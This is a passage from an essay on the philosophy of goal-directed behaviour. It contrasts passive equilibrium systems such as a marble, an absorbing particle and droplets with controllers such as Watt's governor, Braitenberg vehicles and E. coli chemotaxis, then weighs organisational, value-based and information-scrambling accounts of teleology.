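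The independent supply can come from anywhere, as long as a small signal governs a larger flow of energy. Busseniers and colleagues contrast a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind even though it carries no fuel. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a soaring bird as passive because the energy of its flight stays in the air around it. Since they count only active behaviour as purposeful, neither the bird nor the boat could have a purpose on their scheme. That must be a mistake, because the sailor's rudder and sails direct the wind's energy without supplying it, just as Watt's valve directs the steam's.

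The early cyberneticists sometimes put this more strongly. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early survey of the subject, treats energy as irrelevant because what travels round the circuit is information. The amount of energy in the signal is indeed unimportant, but it matters that the signal gates the release of energy. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, a stable system returns to equilibrium without work, whereas a goal-directed system has to do work to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Gating alone is not enough for control, since a gun's trigger releases the energy stored in a cartridge but nothing about the bullet's flight feeds back to alter it.

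The remaining requirement, a signal separable from the action, does the most to exclude the marble. The governor meets it even though its balls both register the engine's speed and push the valve, because the steam changes the speed and we can disconnect the balls from the steam. By contrast, when a weight pushes on a spring through a chain of levers, the same levers carry the push in both directions, so we can't break one path without breaking the other.

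### Settling and regulating

A chemical example shows what a separate signal adds. Suppose a substance forms at a constant rate k₁ and each molecule has the same chance of breaking down, at a rate k₂. Its amount a then changes according to

da/dt = k₁ − k₂a,

and settles at k₁/k₂. Busseniers and colleagues call this process negative feedback and say that its fixed point can be seen as a goal. If 10 units form each minute and half of what is there breaks down, the amount settles at 20. Add 5 units, and it returns to 20.

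It does much worse against a lasting disturbance. If the breakdown rate doubles, the amount falls to 10 and stays there, because nothing raises production to compensate. Now suppose a second process registers the amount and increases production by 9 units a minute for each unit below 20. After the same doubling, the amount settles at 19, a shortfall of 1 instead of 10, as the formula predicts for a loop gain of 9.

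Busseniers and her co-authors recognise that changing either rate moves the fixed point, but they still treat movement towards it as goal-directed. Their own contrast between the leaf and the boat suggests a stricter standard. In the unregulated reaction, the amount of the substance depends on how fast it breaks down, much as the leaf's course depends on the wind. With the second process in place, the amount no longer depends much on the breakdown rate.

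Leonardo Bich, Matteo Mossio, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno (2016) make a similar distinction for living systems in *Biological Regulation*. A network can be stable because its ordinary processes adjust to one another as a disturbance spreads through them. Regulation, on their account, requires a distinct subsystem that responds to the disturbance and changes how those processes run. They describe this subsystem as second-order, because it acts on processes that already keep the system going, and as dynamically decoupled, because its activity does not simply follow from the flows of matter and energy that it governs.

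Decoupling comes in degrees. Watt's governor draws a little power from the engine, and any sensor disturbs what it measures to some extent. Regulation in this sense also requires an organism or something like one, which control does not. A thermostat controls a room's temperature, but the room has no processes of self-maintenance for it to regulate.

### The particle in a current

The absorbing particle climbs a uniform gradient at 30 nanometres a second. If the water flows the other way at 50 nanometres a second, the particle drifts backwards at 20, and after an hour it is 72 micrometres below its starting point. In still water it would have been 108 micrometres above. The difference is 180 micrometres, exactly how far the current flows in an hour, so by Powers's test the particle does not oppose the current.

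A particle swept backwards by a current could still be controlling something, since a torpedo would also be swept backwards by a current faster than its top speed. But as the current pushed the torpedo sideways, its bearing on the ship would change and its rudder would move. The particle moves through the water at 30 nanometres a second whatever the current's speed. If the water carries the solute along with it, the particle's immediate surroundings don't change, so it has nothing to respond to. A bacterium couldn't respond either, because it can't detect a perfectly even current that carries its food along. The current shows that the particle isn't controlling its position in the dish, but not that the bacterium controls something the particle doesn't.

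The particle does better near a peak that a fixed source maintains. Its drift toward the peak grows with distance, as the marble's correction does, so it can balance a weak current. The particle's displacement is the current's speed multiplied by τ, just as the marble's is the force divided by k, and neither formula contains a term for a controller.

The drop lacks the other marks of control. The difference in uptake between its two sides directly moves it, because the extra solute that joins the right side is itself the shift to the right. Holding the drop on a needle would not separate uptake from movement, because the drop would keep growing to one side of the needle. The uneven solution both powers the movement and sets its direction, so no separate signal controls the energy supply.

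The only candidate for a reference value is c_s, the concentration at which solute enters and leaves the drop equally fast. A chemist could raise c_s evenly around the drop, say from 0.01 to 0.02, by adding something that makes the drop's material more soluble. If the drop is almost pure solute, its climbing speed would change by only about 1 per cent. The drop would grow more slowly but still head for the same place.

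Hanczyc's fuelled droplet comes closer to control, because a difference in the water's acidity regulates a supply of energy. But the same reaction responds to the acidity and propels the droplet, so it would be hard to block the response without affecting the propulsion. There is also no sign of an adjustable setting.

### A vehicle with no set point

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of simple machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One of them has a light sensor at each front corner and a motorised wheel at each rear corner. A wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and brighter light makes the motor turn faster. If a lamp stands ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. It also goes faster as it gets closer, and Braitenberg said that it looked aggressive.

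The vehicle responds to a difference between its two sides, much as the absorbing particle does. It has no dial, no stored value and no part that compares a reading with a target. Anyone who thinks control requires a reference value will conclude that the vehicle is only a more elaborate particle.

But the vehicle does control its heading relative to a lamp. Suppose one motor is slightly weak, so that in even light the vehicle veers by 2 degrees a second and drives in a circle every three minutes. Near a lamp, if each degree of misalignment produces 1 degree a second of turn, it will settle with the lamp only 2 degrees off its heading. Unplugging the wires removes this correction. The vehicle's batteries supply the energy, and the light only determines how that energy is divided between the wheels. The point at which the sensor readings match serves as a reference value, although nobody has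 set it. Powers first defines the special value of an input only as the value it has when nothing disturbs it, and a marble's resting place would satisfy that definition.

Rewiring the vehicle shows most clearly how it differs from the particle. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away from the lamp, even though the sensors, motors, batteries and light are unchanged. To make the absorbing particle turn back, we would have to change its material or the solution around it, because there is no separate connection between its response to the solute and its movement that we could rewire.

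The vehicle can also be mistaken in a modest sense. With a dark filter over its left sensor, it settles at a heading where the two readings match but the lamp is off to the left, so it spirals in instead of driving straight. We could try the same thing with the particle by covering its right side with a film that keeps out solute, which would make it move left. But unlike the filter, which doesn't change what the wheels and motors can do, the film stops the right side from growing, and that growth is part of how the particle moves.

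It seems right, then, to count the vehicle as a very simple controller, and to treat a separable signal and a gated supply as more important than an explicit reference value. The vehicle controls its bearing on the lamp but not its distance, since it speeds up and drives straight into the lamp or past it. It is therefore a little generous to say that it seeks the light. Another of Braitenberg's vehicles, in which light slows the wheel on the same side, turns towards the lamp and slows down as it approaches.

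### Is control just more dynamics?

A sceptic can reply that all of this is still dynamics, and that "control" is only a name for dynamics that happens to interest engineers. The governor obeys the same laws of mechanics as the steam engine, so one set of equations can describe both together. The governed speed will be an attractor of those equations, as the bottom of the bowl is for the marble.

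The sceptic is right about the equations. Control is a kind of dynamics, so the useful comparison is between systems that have a separable signal and systems that don't. Easier prediction doesn't set control apart either. Powers gives the example of a bird that turns its head to follow an insect, keeping the insect's image steady on its retina. We can use geometry to predict the turn of its head very accurately while learning almost nothing about its nerves and muscles. But a very steep bowl has the same advantage, because we can predict where a marble in it will be without knowing exactly how steep the sides are.

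Distinguishing control from dynamics helps us identify what would happen if the parts were connected differently. When the light is brighter on the left, one Braitenberg vehicle drives toward the lamp and another drives away from it, and the only relevant difference between them is the wiring. We could accurately list the forces on each vehicle's wheels at every moment, but the list wouldn't show that the same motors and light could serve the opposite purpose. Once we have described the forces on the marble, there is no further connection to describe.

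The distinction also separates faults that look the same from outside. A bedroom may settle at 15 degrees because the heater is too weak, because the thermostat hangs next to a warm lamp, or because someone has turned the dial down, and each fault has a different remedy. When a marble comes to rest away from the middle of its bowl, we can look for a force or a dent, but it makes no sense to ask whether the marble, or the absorbing particle, has misread its position or has the wrong setting.

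## What does a bacterium do that the particle does not?

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two micrometres long, can climb a gradient of sugar or amino acid without turning itself to face uphill. Rotary motors in its surface spin long filaments called flagella. When the motors turn counter-clockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight run. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, leaving it facing in a more or less random direction.

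A run lasts about a second and covers roughly 20 micrometres, a distance that takes the absorbing particle 11 minutes in the worked example. A tumble lasts about a tenth of a second. The cell does not control its new heading, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of attractant is rising, so it keeps a good heading for longer. This bias is enough to make it climb steadily. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, calculate that if the share of receptors bound to attractant changes by less than 1 per cent a second, the cell drifts uphill at about one micrometre a second. That is a small fraction of its swimming speed but about 30 times the speed of the particle.

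The cell detects the gradient by comparing concentrations at different times, not at its two ends. If the concentration doubles over a millimetre, it differs by only 0.14 per cent between the ends of the cell, but it changes by 1.4 per cent during a run straight uphill. In 1972 the biochemists Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this comparison over time in a related bacterium, *Salmonella*. They rapidly mixed swimming cells into a solution with a higher, uniform concentration of attractant. The cells had no gradient to climb, yet for a while they swam without tumbling, as if they were heading uphill. The same uniform rise would make the absorbing particle take up solute faster but would not make it drift, because its drift depends only on the gradient.

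Later experiments with brief pulses of attractant showed that *E. coli* in effect compares the average concentration over the last second with the average over the three seconds or so before that. A much longer memory would be of little use, because collisions with water molecules turn the cell by about 90 degrees within ten seconds.

### From the receptors to the motors

Receptors span the cell's membrane, and attractant molecules bind to the part that faces the water. Inside the cell, the receptors form complexes with an enzyme called CheA. When a complex is active, CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which diffuses to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. A bound attractant makes the complex less likely to be active, so within a few tenths of a second less CheY has phosphate attached and the current run lasts longer.

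Two more enzymes keep a cell in rich water from running indefinitely. CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB removes them. Methyl groups make a receptor complex more active, so they can offset the effect of bound attractant. This adjustment takes seconds to minutes, depending on the size of the change in concentration. Because of the delay, the methyl groups reflect the recent concentration while the bound attractant reflects the current one, and the receptors' activity depends on the difference.

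Mutants show that sensing and swimming are separable. A cell without CheY still binds attractant and still swims, but it hardly ever tumbles and cannot climb a gradient, because the link between its receptors and its motors is broken. A flow of protons into the cell powers the motors, and the attractant affects only which way they turn.

### Adaptation as integral feedback

After a lasting change in concentration, the tumbling rate returns almost exactly to its earlier value, which biologists call exact adaptation. Barkai and Leibler wanted to know how a cell could manage this without finely adjusted chemistry. In the simplest version of their answer, CheR always works at full speed, while CheB acts only on active receptors. If M is the amount of methylated receptor and A is the activity, then

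dM/dt = V_R − V_B A/(K + A).

V_R and V_B are the top speeds of the two enzymes, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. Methylation stops changing only when A reaches

A* = K V_R/(V_B − V_R).

The attractant concentration does not appear in this formula, so the activity settles at A* at any concentration. When the activity is below A*, CheR adds methyl groups faster than CheB removes them, which raises the activity. The reverse happens when the activity is above A*.

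In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) identified this arrangement as integral feedback, in which the correction keeps building for as long as an error lasts. Watt's governor needs a lasting error to hold its valve in a new position, but in the bacterium the accumulated methyl groups hold the correction in place after the error has gone. Yi and colleagues argue that any robust mechanism for exact adaptation must include some form of integral control.

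The same loop produces the comparison over time. Suppose that gaps between A and A* close on a time scale T, while rising attractant lowers the activity at a rate s. Then

dA/dt = (A* − A)/T − s,

and during a steady climb the gap settles at A* − A = sT. The gap is therefore proportional to how fast the concentration is rising. If T is 3 seconds and the attractant lowers the activity by 1 per cent of its normal value each second, the activity stays 3 per cent low on the way up and 3 per cent high on the way down. The motors respond steeply to CheY, so even this small gap changes the length of runs. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* likewise treats adaptation as a consequence of sensing changes over time, and predicts that more CheR would shorten the cell's memory.

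Barkai and Leibler tested the design by randomly doubling or halving every parameter of a model cell. More than 80 per cent of the altered versions still came within 15 per cent of exact adaptation. Alon, Surette and colleagues then changed the amounts of the proteins in living *E. coli*. The time the cells took to adapt and their steady tumbling rate varied widely, but the precision of adaptation did not. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) cautions that perfect adaptation may be very rare in living cells. A close approximation may serve a cell just as well.

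Adaptation keeps the cell sensitive across about five orders of magnitude of concentration, according to *Robustness and Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a recorded MIT lecture. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* adds that the response depends on the relative change, so a 10 per cent rise has much the same effect in weak and strong solutions. Human senses often work this way, but such a response is not enough to show sensing, because a plain bead in a salt gradient also responds to relative changes and has no senses.

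### What the bacterium controls

By Powers's test, *E. coli* controls the activity of its own receptors. Added attractant disturbs this activity and methylation restores it, except in cells that lack the two enzymes. The cell does not control its position or the concentration around it. In a uniform solution, it soon returns to its usual tumbling rate, whether the solution is rich or poor in attractant.

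The bacterium's tumbling depends on how far its activity is from A*, whereas the growing drop's speed does not depend on how far the surrounding concentration is from c_s. This makes A* more of a reference value than c_s, even though each is just the point at which two opposite processes balance. Neither is a stored number, but Watt's governor has no stored number either. The cell can also shift A* by making more or less of an enzyme, without rebuilding its receptors or motors.

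Swimming uphill, however, pushes the bacterium's receptor activity below A*, and staying still would restore it better, so we shouldn't conclude that the bacterium swims in order to keep the activity at A*. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that a cell's turns affect what it senses next, which can keep its sensors away from their resting state. There is therefore another loop, which passes through the water. When a run takes the cell downhill, the activity rises, a tumble comes sooner, and the next heading is likely to be better. This loop controls direction only crudely, since each correction is a random turn, but it satisfies the definition of control. The methylation loop is far more precise, and it contributes to the climb by keeping the sensors usable.

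The particle's failure to hold its position in a uniform current is no evidence that it lacks a goal, because the current sweeps the bacterium away too. Neither one's feedback loop detects such a current. If goal-seeking required resisting it, bacteria would not count as seeking food, and neither would a fish in mid-ocean that swims towards a smell while the whole body of water drifts.

### Attractants that do not feed the cell

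In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use. Fucose, for example, resembles the sugar galactose closely enough to bind to the same receptor, but the cell cannot metabolise it. Adler also found mutants that could metabolise certain attractants but no longer swam towards them, and reported that some chemicals the cell uses extensively do not attract it. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) quotes his conclusion that extensive metabolism of an attractant "is not required, or sufficient, for chemotaxis".

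Adler's evidence that a cell's ability to metabolize a chemical is not enough to make that chemical an attractant has weakened a little. One of his examples was glycerol, which feeds the cell but did not seem to attract it. In 1997, other researchers observed chemotaxis towards glycerol at similar concentrations. The evidence from attractants that cells cannot use remains strong.

Whether a bacterium that swims up a gradient of fucose is making a mistake depends on its goal. It is succeeding if its goal is to reach whatever binds to its receptors, but not if its goal is food. The same question arises for Wright's plankton, which track light but benefit from something that usually accompanies it. Barandiaran and Rama hold that explanations in terms of goals must allow for error, and they describe two ways to determine what counts as one. The first appeals to the history of natural selection,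 which presumably preserved the receptor because galactose is food. The second appeals to what the organism now needs to maintain itself. Either would make swimming toward fucose a mistake, but both rely on facts that a description of the receptors and motors leaves out.

Macnab and Koshland's cells made a different kind of mistake, unrelated to food. In nature, when attractant rises during a run, the cell is usually swimming up a gradient. The experimenters raised the concentration everywhere at once, and the cells extended their runs even though there was no gradient to climb. The cells correctly detected a change over time but responded as if it were a change from place to place.

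The absorbing particle can't make that mistake because it compares nothing over time. To look for the other kind of mistake, we could offer it a decoy, a solute that it takes up readily but that later makes it fall apart. The particle would drift up the decoy's gradient and be destroyed. We might call this bad for the particle, but nothing would have misled it, because its uptake on the richer side is the movement itself, not a sign of something else that might be missing. The droplets in the worm egg also make no mistake when they drift away from the richer end, since they follow the excess over c_s.

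A critic can redescribe the bacterium in the same way, as something that merely extends its runs when its receptor activity is low. On that description it never errs. The redescription is less satisfying for the bacterium because it doesn't explain why low activity lengthens runs instead of shortening them. We can explain this by adding that low activity usually accompanies swimming up the gradient and finding food. For the particle, the chemistry of uptake already explains the direction of drift.

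### When metabolism does the steering

Some bacteria would not be attracted to fucose or chemicals like it. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* is attracted only to chemicals it can metabolise, and blocking its metabolism of one attractant eliminates its response to that attractant but not to others. Egbert and colleagues simulated a cell with no receptors and no signalling pathway to find out how little machinery such behaviour needs.

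The simulated cell contains a catalyst that promotes its own production from two resources, one supplying material and the other energy. The catalyst also breaks down, so it disappears if the resources run out. At each step the cell either runs or tumbles on the spot, and its chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst. A well-fed cell therefore stays where it is, and a starving one wanders off. When the researchers spread 100 cells evenly over a square with food concentrated in one region, the cells gathered there.

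The same rule reproduced several findings from real bacteria. An alternative food spread evenly over the square stopped the cells from gathering at the richest spot, because they were already making enough catalyst. When two foods were in different corners, a chemical that blocked the use of one made the cells leave only that food's corner. A poison repelled the cells although they had no receptor for it. In another run, a substance attracted only cells that had already picked up a second substance needed to use it. When gradients of material and energy ran at right angles with a patch of poison between them, the cells gathered where the combination let their metabolism continue.

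But the cells wander at random and stop where conditions are good, rather than climbing a gradient as *E. coli* does. Egbert and colleagues call this selective stopping. The rule for particles of varying speed applies here, since a cell stays in place while it tumbles. Cells that tumble nine-tenths of the time when in rich water and one-tenth of the time when in poor water will be nine times as common in rich water, even though no cell compares two concentrations. By the stricter definition this is chemokinesis, but Egbert and colleagues count any reliable approach to a chemical as chemotaxis, whatever its mechanism. They report elsewhere that adding one more reactant can turn selective stopping into gradient climbing.

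The simulated cell falls between the particle and *E. coli*. Its catalyst both sustains the cell and affects its movement. Yet we could cut the catalyst's link to tumbling and leave the metabolism running, whereas we cannot separate the particle's uptake from its movement. Unlike *E. coli*, the cell is not attracted to a chemical that does not feed it. But a mediocre food supply can still keep it from reaching a better one nearby.

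It is less clear how much depends on the metabolism sustaining itself. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reaction, without a catalyst that promotes its own production, would have captured much of the behaviour. The simulated cells also use no energy to move and never deplete their surroundings, and the researchers chose the reaction rates by hand to produce the effects they wanted to study. There is some evidence that real cells use a similar mechanism. Fumarate, a product of metabolism, acts directly on the motors of *E. coli* and makes tumbling more likely, but as of 2010 nobody had tested whether it guides the cell. Egbert's follow-up, *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2013), found situations in which steering by metabolism alone fails to prolong a simulated cell's survival, and others in which steering by the environment alone fails. A simple switch between the two did better.

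### Does a bacterium weigh its goals?

The philosopher Hugh Desmond thinks agency requires more than goal-seeking. In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, he argues that if natural selection has settled how an organism will respond to each stimulus, the organism is no more the cause of its behaviour than a robot lawnmower is. In his view, an organism acts as an agent when its inherited goals conflict and do not determine what it should do. For example, a gazelle that is feeding as a lion approaches has to resolve the conflict between food and safety. Desmond calls this deliberation, though he doesn't think it requires a mind. He compares it to symmetry breaking in physics, as when cooling iron becomes magnetised in one of many equally likely directions.

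*E. coli* also faces conflicting signals. Its Tar receptor attracts it to aspartate and repels it from some metal ions, and its Tsr receptor attracts it to serine and repels it from leucine. Oxygen can attract or repel it. When signals compete, the cells sometimes pause, which Desmond takes as a sign that their goals are evenly balanced. He notes that how strongly a chemical attracts *E. coli* is only loosely related to how well it helps the cell grow. He acknowledges that the evidence does not yet show whether natural selection has determined how the cell resolves these conflicts.

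What is known about the signalling suggests that the bacterium combines signals by a fixed formula. The receptors all act on the same supply of CheY, so an attractant and a repellent can partly cancel out before the signal reaches the motors. *Control of the receptor for galactose taxis in Salmonella typhimurium* reports that the response to galactose is proportional to the number of galactose receptors, and that cells with many of them respond less to ribose when galactose is present. This looks like addition, with the receptor numbers as weights. Desmond denies that a judge who applies a fixed formula is deliberating, and by that standard the bacterium isn't deliberating either. He could reply that receptor numbers vary between cells for reasons that selection did not fix, but chance differences in the weights would not turn the addition into a decision.

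Desmond also considers a rock that balances on a ledge until the wind tips it one way or the other. He denies that the rock is an agent because Newton's laws have decided its fall in advance. But physical laws govern the bacterium just as strictly, so this can't be the difference between them. His better reply is that calling something an agent has to explain its behaviour better than the alternatives do, and calling the rock an agent explains nothing extra. The same is true of an absorbing particle halfway between two equal peaks, which a random jolt would send towards one of them. Desmond also takes an organism's goals as given and asks how it chooses among them, so his account can't settle whether the bacterium or the particle has a goal at all.

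### Particle, droplet and bacterium

Hanczyc's droplet carries its own fuel and moves towards more alkaline water. It belongs in the comparison because its energy supply is more like the bacterium's than the particle's.

| | Absorbing particle | Fuelled droplet | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Nothing beyond uptake itself | The surface reaction responds to acidity | Receptors bind attractant without consuming it |
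| Memory | None | None inside, though its waste marks where it has been | Methyl groups, over a few seconds in a gentle gradient |
| Separable signal | No | Doubtful, because one reaction both responds and propels | Yes, CheY with phosphate attached |
| Energy supply | The uneven solution | Fuel inside the droplet | The cell's metabolism, through a flow of protons |
| Possibility of error | Only against a goal that an observer assigns | Only against a goal that an observer assigns | About direction, and about food if food is its goal |

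Memory is the most obvious difference between the bacterium and the particle, but a lasting trace of the past is not enough for control. The growing drop has such a trace in its radius, because it keeps all the solute it takes up and so is larger after passing through richer water. But the radius does not appear in the formula for the drop's drift, so this trace does not affect where the drop goes. The bacterium's methyl groups, by contrast, affect when it next tumbles. Memory isn't necessary for control either, because the vehicle that turns towards a lamp has none. The separable signal matters more, since it lets the bacterium's response to a chemical change independently of both its movement and the food that the chemical usually indicates.

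## Must something be at stake for the system itself?

A thermostat has the separable signal that the absorbing particle lacks, and it controls the temperature of a room. But nothing happens to the thermostat if the room gets cold, whereas a bacterium that can't find food eventually dies. Because of this difference, some philosophers of biology think the thermostat's goal belongs to its maker or user, while the bacterium's goal is its own, since the bacterium's activity keeps it in existence.

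### How a goal could belong to an organism

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, develop this view in detail. A heart pumps blood, and the blood keeps the body's tissues alive, including the heart, so pumping helps explain why the heart still exists. Mossio and Bich identify an organism's goal with the conditions of its own existence. They call this goal intrinsic and a knife's goal of cutting extrinsic, because cutting does nothing to maintain the knife. Today's heartbeats sustain the tissue that will produce tomorrow's, so no effect comes before its cause.

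They think the cybernetic definition of a goal leaves out this difference. In cybernetics, a feedback mechanism's goal is the range within which it keeps some variable, whether a designer chose that range or the system would perish outside it.

But circular causation is too common to distinguish organisms from other things. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, and rivers fill lakes whose water evaporates into clouds. Some philosophers accept that the water cycle is teleological. Mossio and Bich reject this by distinguishing processes from constraints. A constraint channels a process but stays unchanged while the process happens. For example, a slope guides a rolling ball, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction without being used up. The ball doesn't make the slope, and the water cycle doesn't make its main constraints, such as the shape of the land that directs the river. A river does dig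 its bed, but the cycle would continue if it didn't.

In a cell, the constraints maintain one another. Enzymes help to build the membrane, the membrane stops the enzymes from drifting away, and other enzymes replace those that wear out. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence closure, though the cell still needs a constant flow of energy and matter from outside. They borrow a comparison with a heat engine from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. The engine's cylinder and piston make expanding gas do work instead of letting its energy disperse. A cell also turns a flow of energy into work, but it uses some of that work to rebuild its equivalent of the cylinder and piston.

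Closure also gives the system a standard of success, since the system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. Mossio and Bich think this standard is more basic than one drawn from past natural selection, because selection requires organisms that can already keep themselves alive. A cell that chemists had assembled from scratch would have no ancestors, and so no goal on the selection account, but it would have one on Mossio and Bich's account if it achieved closure.

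The absorbing particle doesn't achieve closure. Its surface channels the uptake of solute, but the particle doesn't have to do anything to keep its surface. In water at concentration c_s it would stay unchanged indefinitely, and climbing the gradient wouldn't help it last.

### Responding before it is too late

A system that maintains itself may still do nothing about threats to its survival. In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, meaning that their processes continually produce the components that carry out those processes. In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) recounts the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo's objection that this standard is all or nothing. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so a cell whose food is running out meets the standard as fully as a cell in rich broth.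 Di Paolo also requires adaptivity, which means that the system must register how close it is to the limit beyond which it would fall apart, and act on whether it is heading toward that limit.

A simple model of a protocell, a chemical forerunner of a living cell, shows what adaptivity adds. Let a be the amount of a catalyst that promotes its own production, and F the food supply:

da/dt = F a²/(1 + a²) − a.

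The first term is production and the second is breakdown. The unit of time is the average lifetime of a catalyst molecule. If F is 2.5, production balances breakdown at a = 2, which is stable, and at a = 0.5, which is a tipping point. A protocell with more than 0.5 returns to 2, while one with less loses all its catalyst.

If the food supply falls to 1.9, breakdown exceeds production at every amount of catalyst, so the protocell will die unless something changes. But the catalyst takes about 15 units of time to fall from 2 to 0.5, and the protocell will recover if it reaches water with more food before then. A protocell that drifts the same way however much catalyst it has can survive only by luck. An adaptive one would respond to the fall in catalyst while there was still time. The cells that Egbert and colleagues simulated do this crudely, by wandering more as their catalyst runs low.

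Adaptivity is a kind of control in which the limits of survival take the place of a set point. The swimming of *E. coli* does not fit this definition well, because its receptors detect attractant rather than how well the cell is doing. It will therefore swim towards fucose, even when it cannot metabolise it. *Azospirillum*, which is attracted only to chemicals it can metabolise, fits Di Paolo's description better.

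### Does the end have to be good for something?

Bedau explains the equilibrium problem in terms of value. A pendulum can swing back to rest without benefiting anything, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker. To test the idea, he imagines an animal whose organ of balance contains something like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is. In both cases the marble moves as it would in any bowl, but its movement now helps the animal or the people, and Bedau says it has become part of a goal-directed system.

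Bedau denies that the marble's more complicated surroundings determine whether it has a goal, since an elaborate solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would have a goal. This argument is weaker against Mossio and Bich, because a solar system lacks an animal's organisation.

The marble example is also weaker than it seems, because the animal was presumably goal-directed already, and the goal of staying upright is the animal's. The marble has acquired a function, as a chair does. Similarly, a chemist could use the absorbing particle to locate a leak of solute, but the goal of finding the leak would be the chemist's.

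Bedau says that something is good for a thing only if the thing has interests of its own, which don't depend on what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's survival and flourishing. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water, but the water isn't good for the vortex, which has no interests. Bedau admits that explaining why plants have interests and vortices don't would take a theory of value, which he doesn't provide. The organisational account could fill this gap if closure is what gives a thing interests.

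Bedau's proposal is a problem for anyone who wants a value-free science. If he is right, a full description of a system's causes and effects doesn't settle whether it is goal-directed. Anyone who thinks that observers project value onto nature, as the philosopher J. Baird Callicott does, may have to say that they project goals onto it too. Bedau replies that he means "good" only in the sense that water is good for a plant, which has nothing to do with justice or moral rightness, and that botanists can tell by observation whether a plant is flourishing. But if the botanist is measuring growth and survival, a critic can ask what the word "good" adds. A crystal also grows and lasts, so Bedau still has to explain why growth counts as flourishing in a plant but not in a crystal.

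### The scrambling test

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure how much a system's responses to its surroundings help keep it in existence. They destroy the match between the system and its surroundings, leaving everything else unchanged, and then see how much worse the system does over time.

They measure how well a system keeps itself in existence with a viability function, V. Suppose we have many copies of the system, and a fraction p(x) of them are in state x. Then

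V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is the negative of the entropy of the system's state. If every copy is in the same state, V is 0. If the copies are spread evenly over 1,024 states, V is −10 bits. They chose this measure partly because living things occupy a tiny fraction of the ways in which their atoms could be arranged, so a system that stays alive must keep its entropy low. The value of the information is the viability that scrambling removes by a chosen time τ:

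ΔV = V(actual, at τ) − V(scrambled, at τ).

One way to scramble the information is to pair each system at the start with surroundings drawn at random from those of the other systems, which destroys the information it already has. Another is to keep the original pairings but make each later response independent of the surroundings at that moment. The second method suits a bacterium because it keeps acquiring information as it swims.

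Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the first kind with three cases. If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the next year, so ΔV is close to zero. ΔV is also low for hurricanes, which would be about as likely to last the next hour if we moved them to other warm seas under cool air. But birds that have hidden food for the winter would be more likely to die in an unfamiliar forest, so their ΔV is high. ΔV can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would do better if its information were scrambled.

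A computer model shows that a system can have more information than it needs. Food lies in one of five places in a row, and the simulated agent starts in the middle place knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. The agent can eat any food within one place of it, so it doesn't need to know which of the three middle places holds the food. Only 1.37 of the 2.32 bits affect its survival. Scrambling all of its information lowers its viability by 22.1 bits after five steps.

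### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the second kind of scrambling to a simulated forager. The forager moves across a plane at constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when it runs out. Food appears at random places and decays. When food comes within the sensor's range R, the forager turns and travels straight towards it. It collects any food that comes within a smaller distance r, which was a quarter of R in the simulations.

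The researchers added noise to the forager's heading to scramble its information. At noise level η, the heading could be wrong by any angle up to 180η degrees either way, so the sensor is perfect at η = 0 and the heading is random at η = 1. Each sighting provides log₂(1/η) bits about the direction of the food. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels and measured viability by average lifetime.

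A little noise made almost no difference. Beyond a threshold, lifetimes dropped sharply. The threshold follows from geometry, because a forager that sights food at distance R will miss it if its path passes more than r to one side. The largest harmless error is therefore the angle whose sine is r/R, and

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R).

With r/R equal to a quarter, the forager can be wrong by about 14.5 degrees, so η_c is about 0.08, or 3.6 bits per sighting. Any further precision only shortens its path slightly. A forager with a useless sensor still runs into some food. If it starts with half a tank and moves at the speed used in the main simulations, Sowinski and colleagues' formula gives it an average lifetime of about 0.83 times the life of a full tank, compared with 0.5 if it found no food.

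The threshold stayed the same when the researchers varied the forager's speed or had it search by a random walk or other patterns of movement. The result is therefore robust evidence about how accurately a forager has to aim. It is weaker evidence about what makes something a forager, since the program already specifies a sensor, a target and a fuel tank.

### Two drops in the same dish

The scrambling test can also distinguish two drops that behave identically on camera. Suppose a drop starts in the middle of a round dish, with a source of solute placed at random at the north, south, east or west edge. The drop moves by surface tension at half a millimetre a second and reaches the source, five centimetres away, in 100 seconds. One kind of drop, the perishable drop, dissolves after 150 seconds unless it has reached the source, where it lasts. The other kind, the durable drop, lasts equally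 long anywhere.

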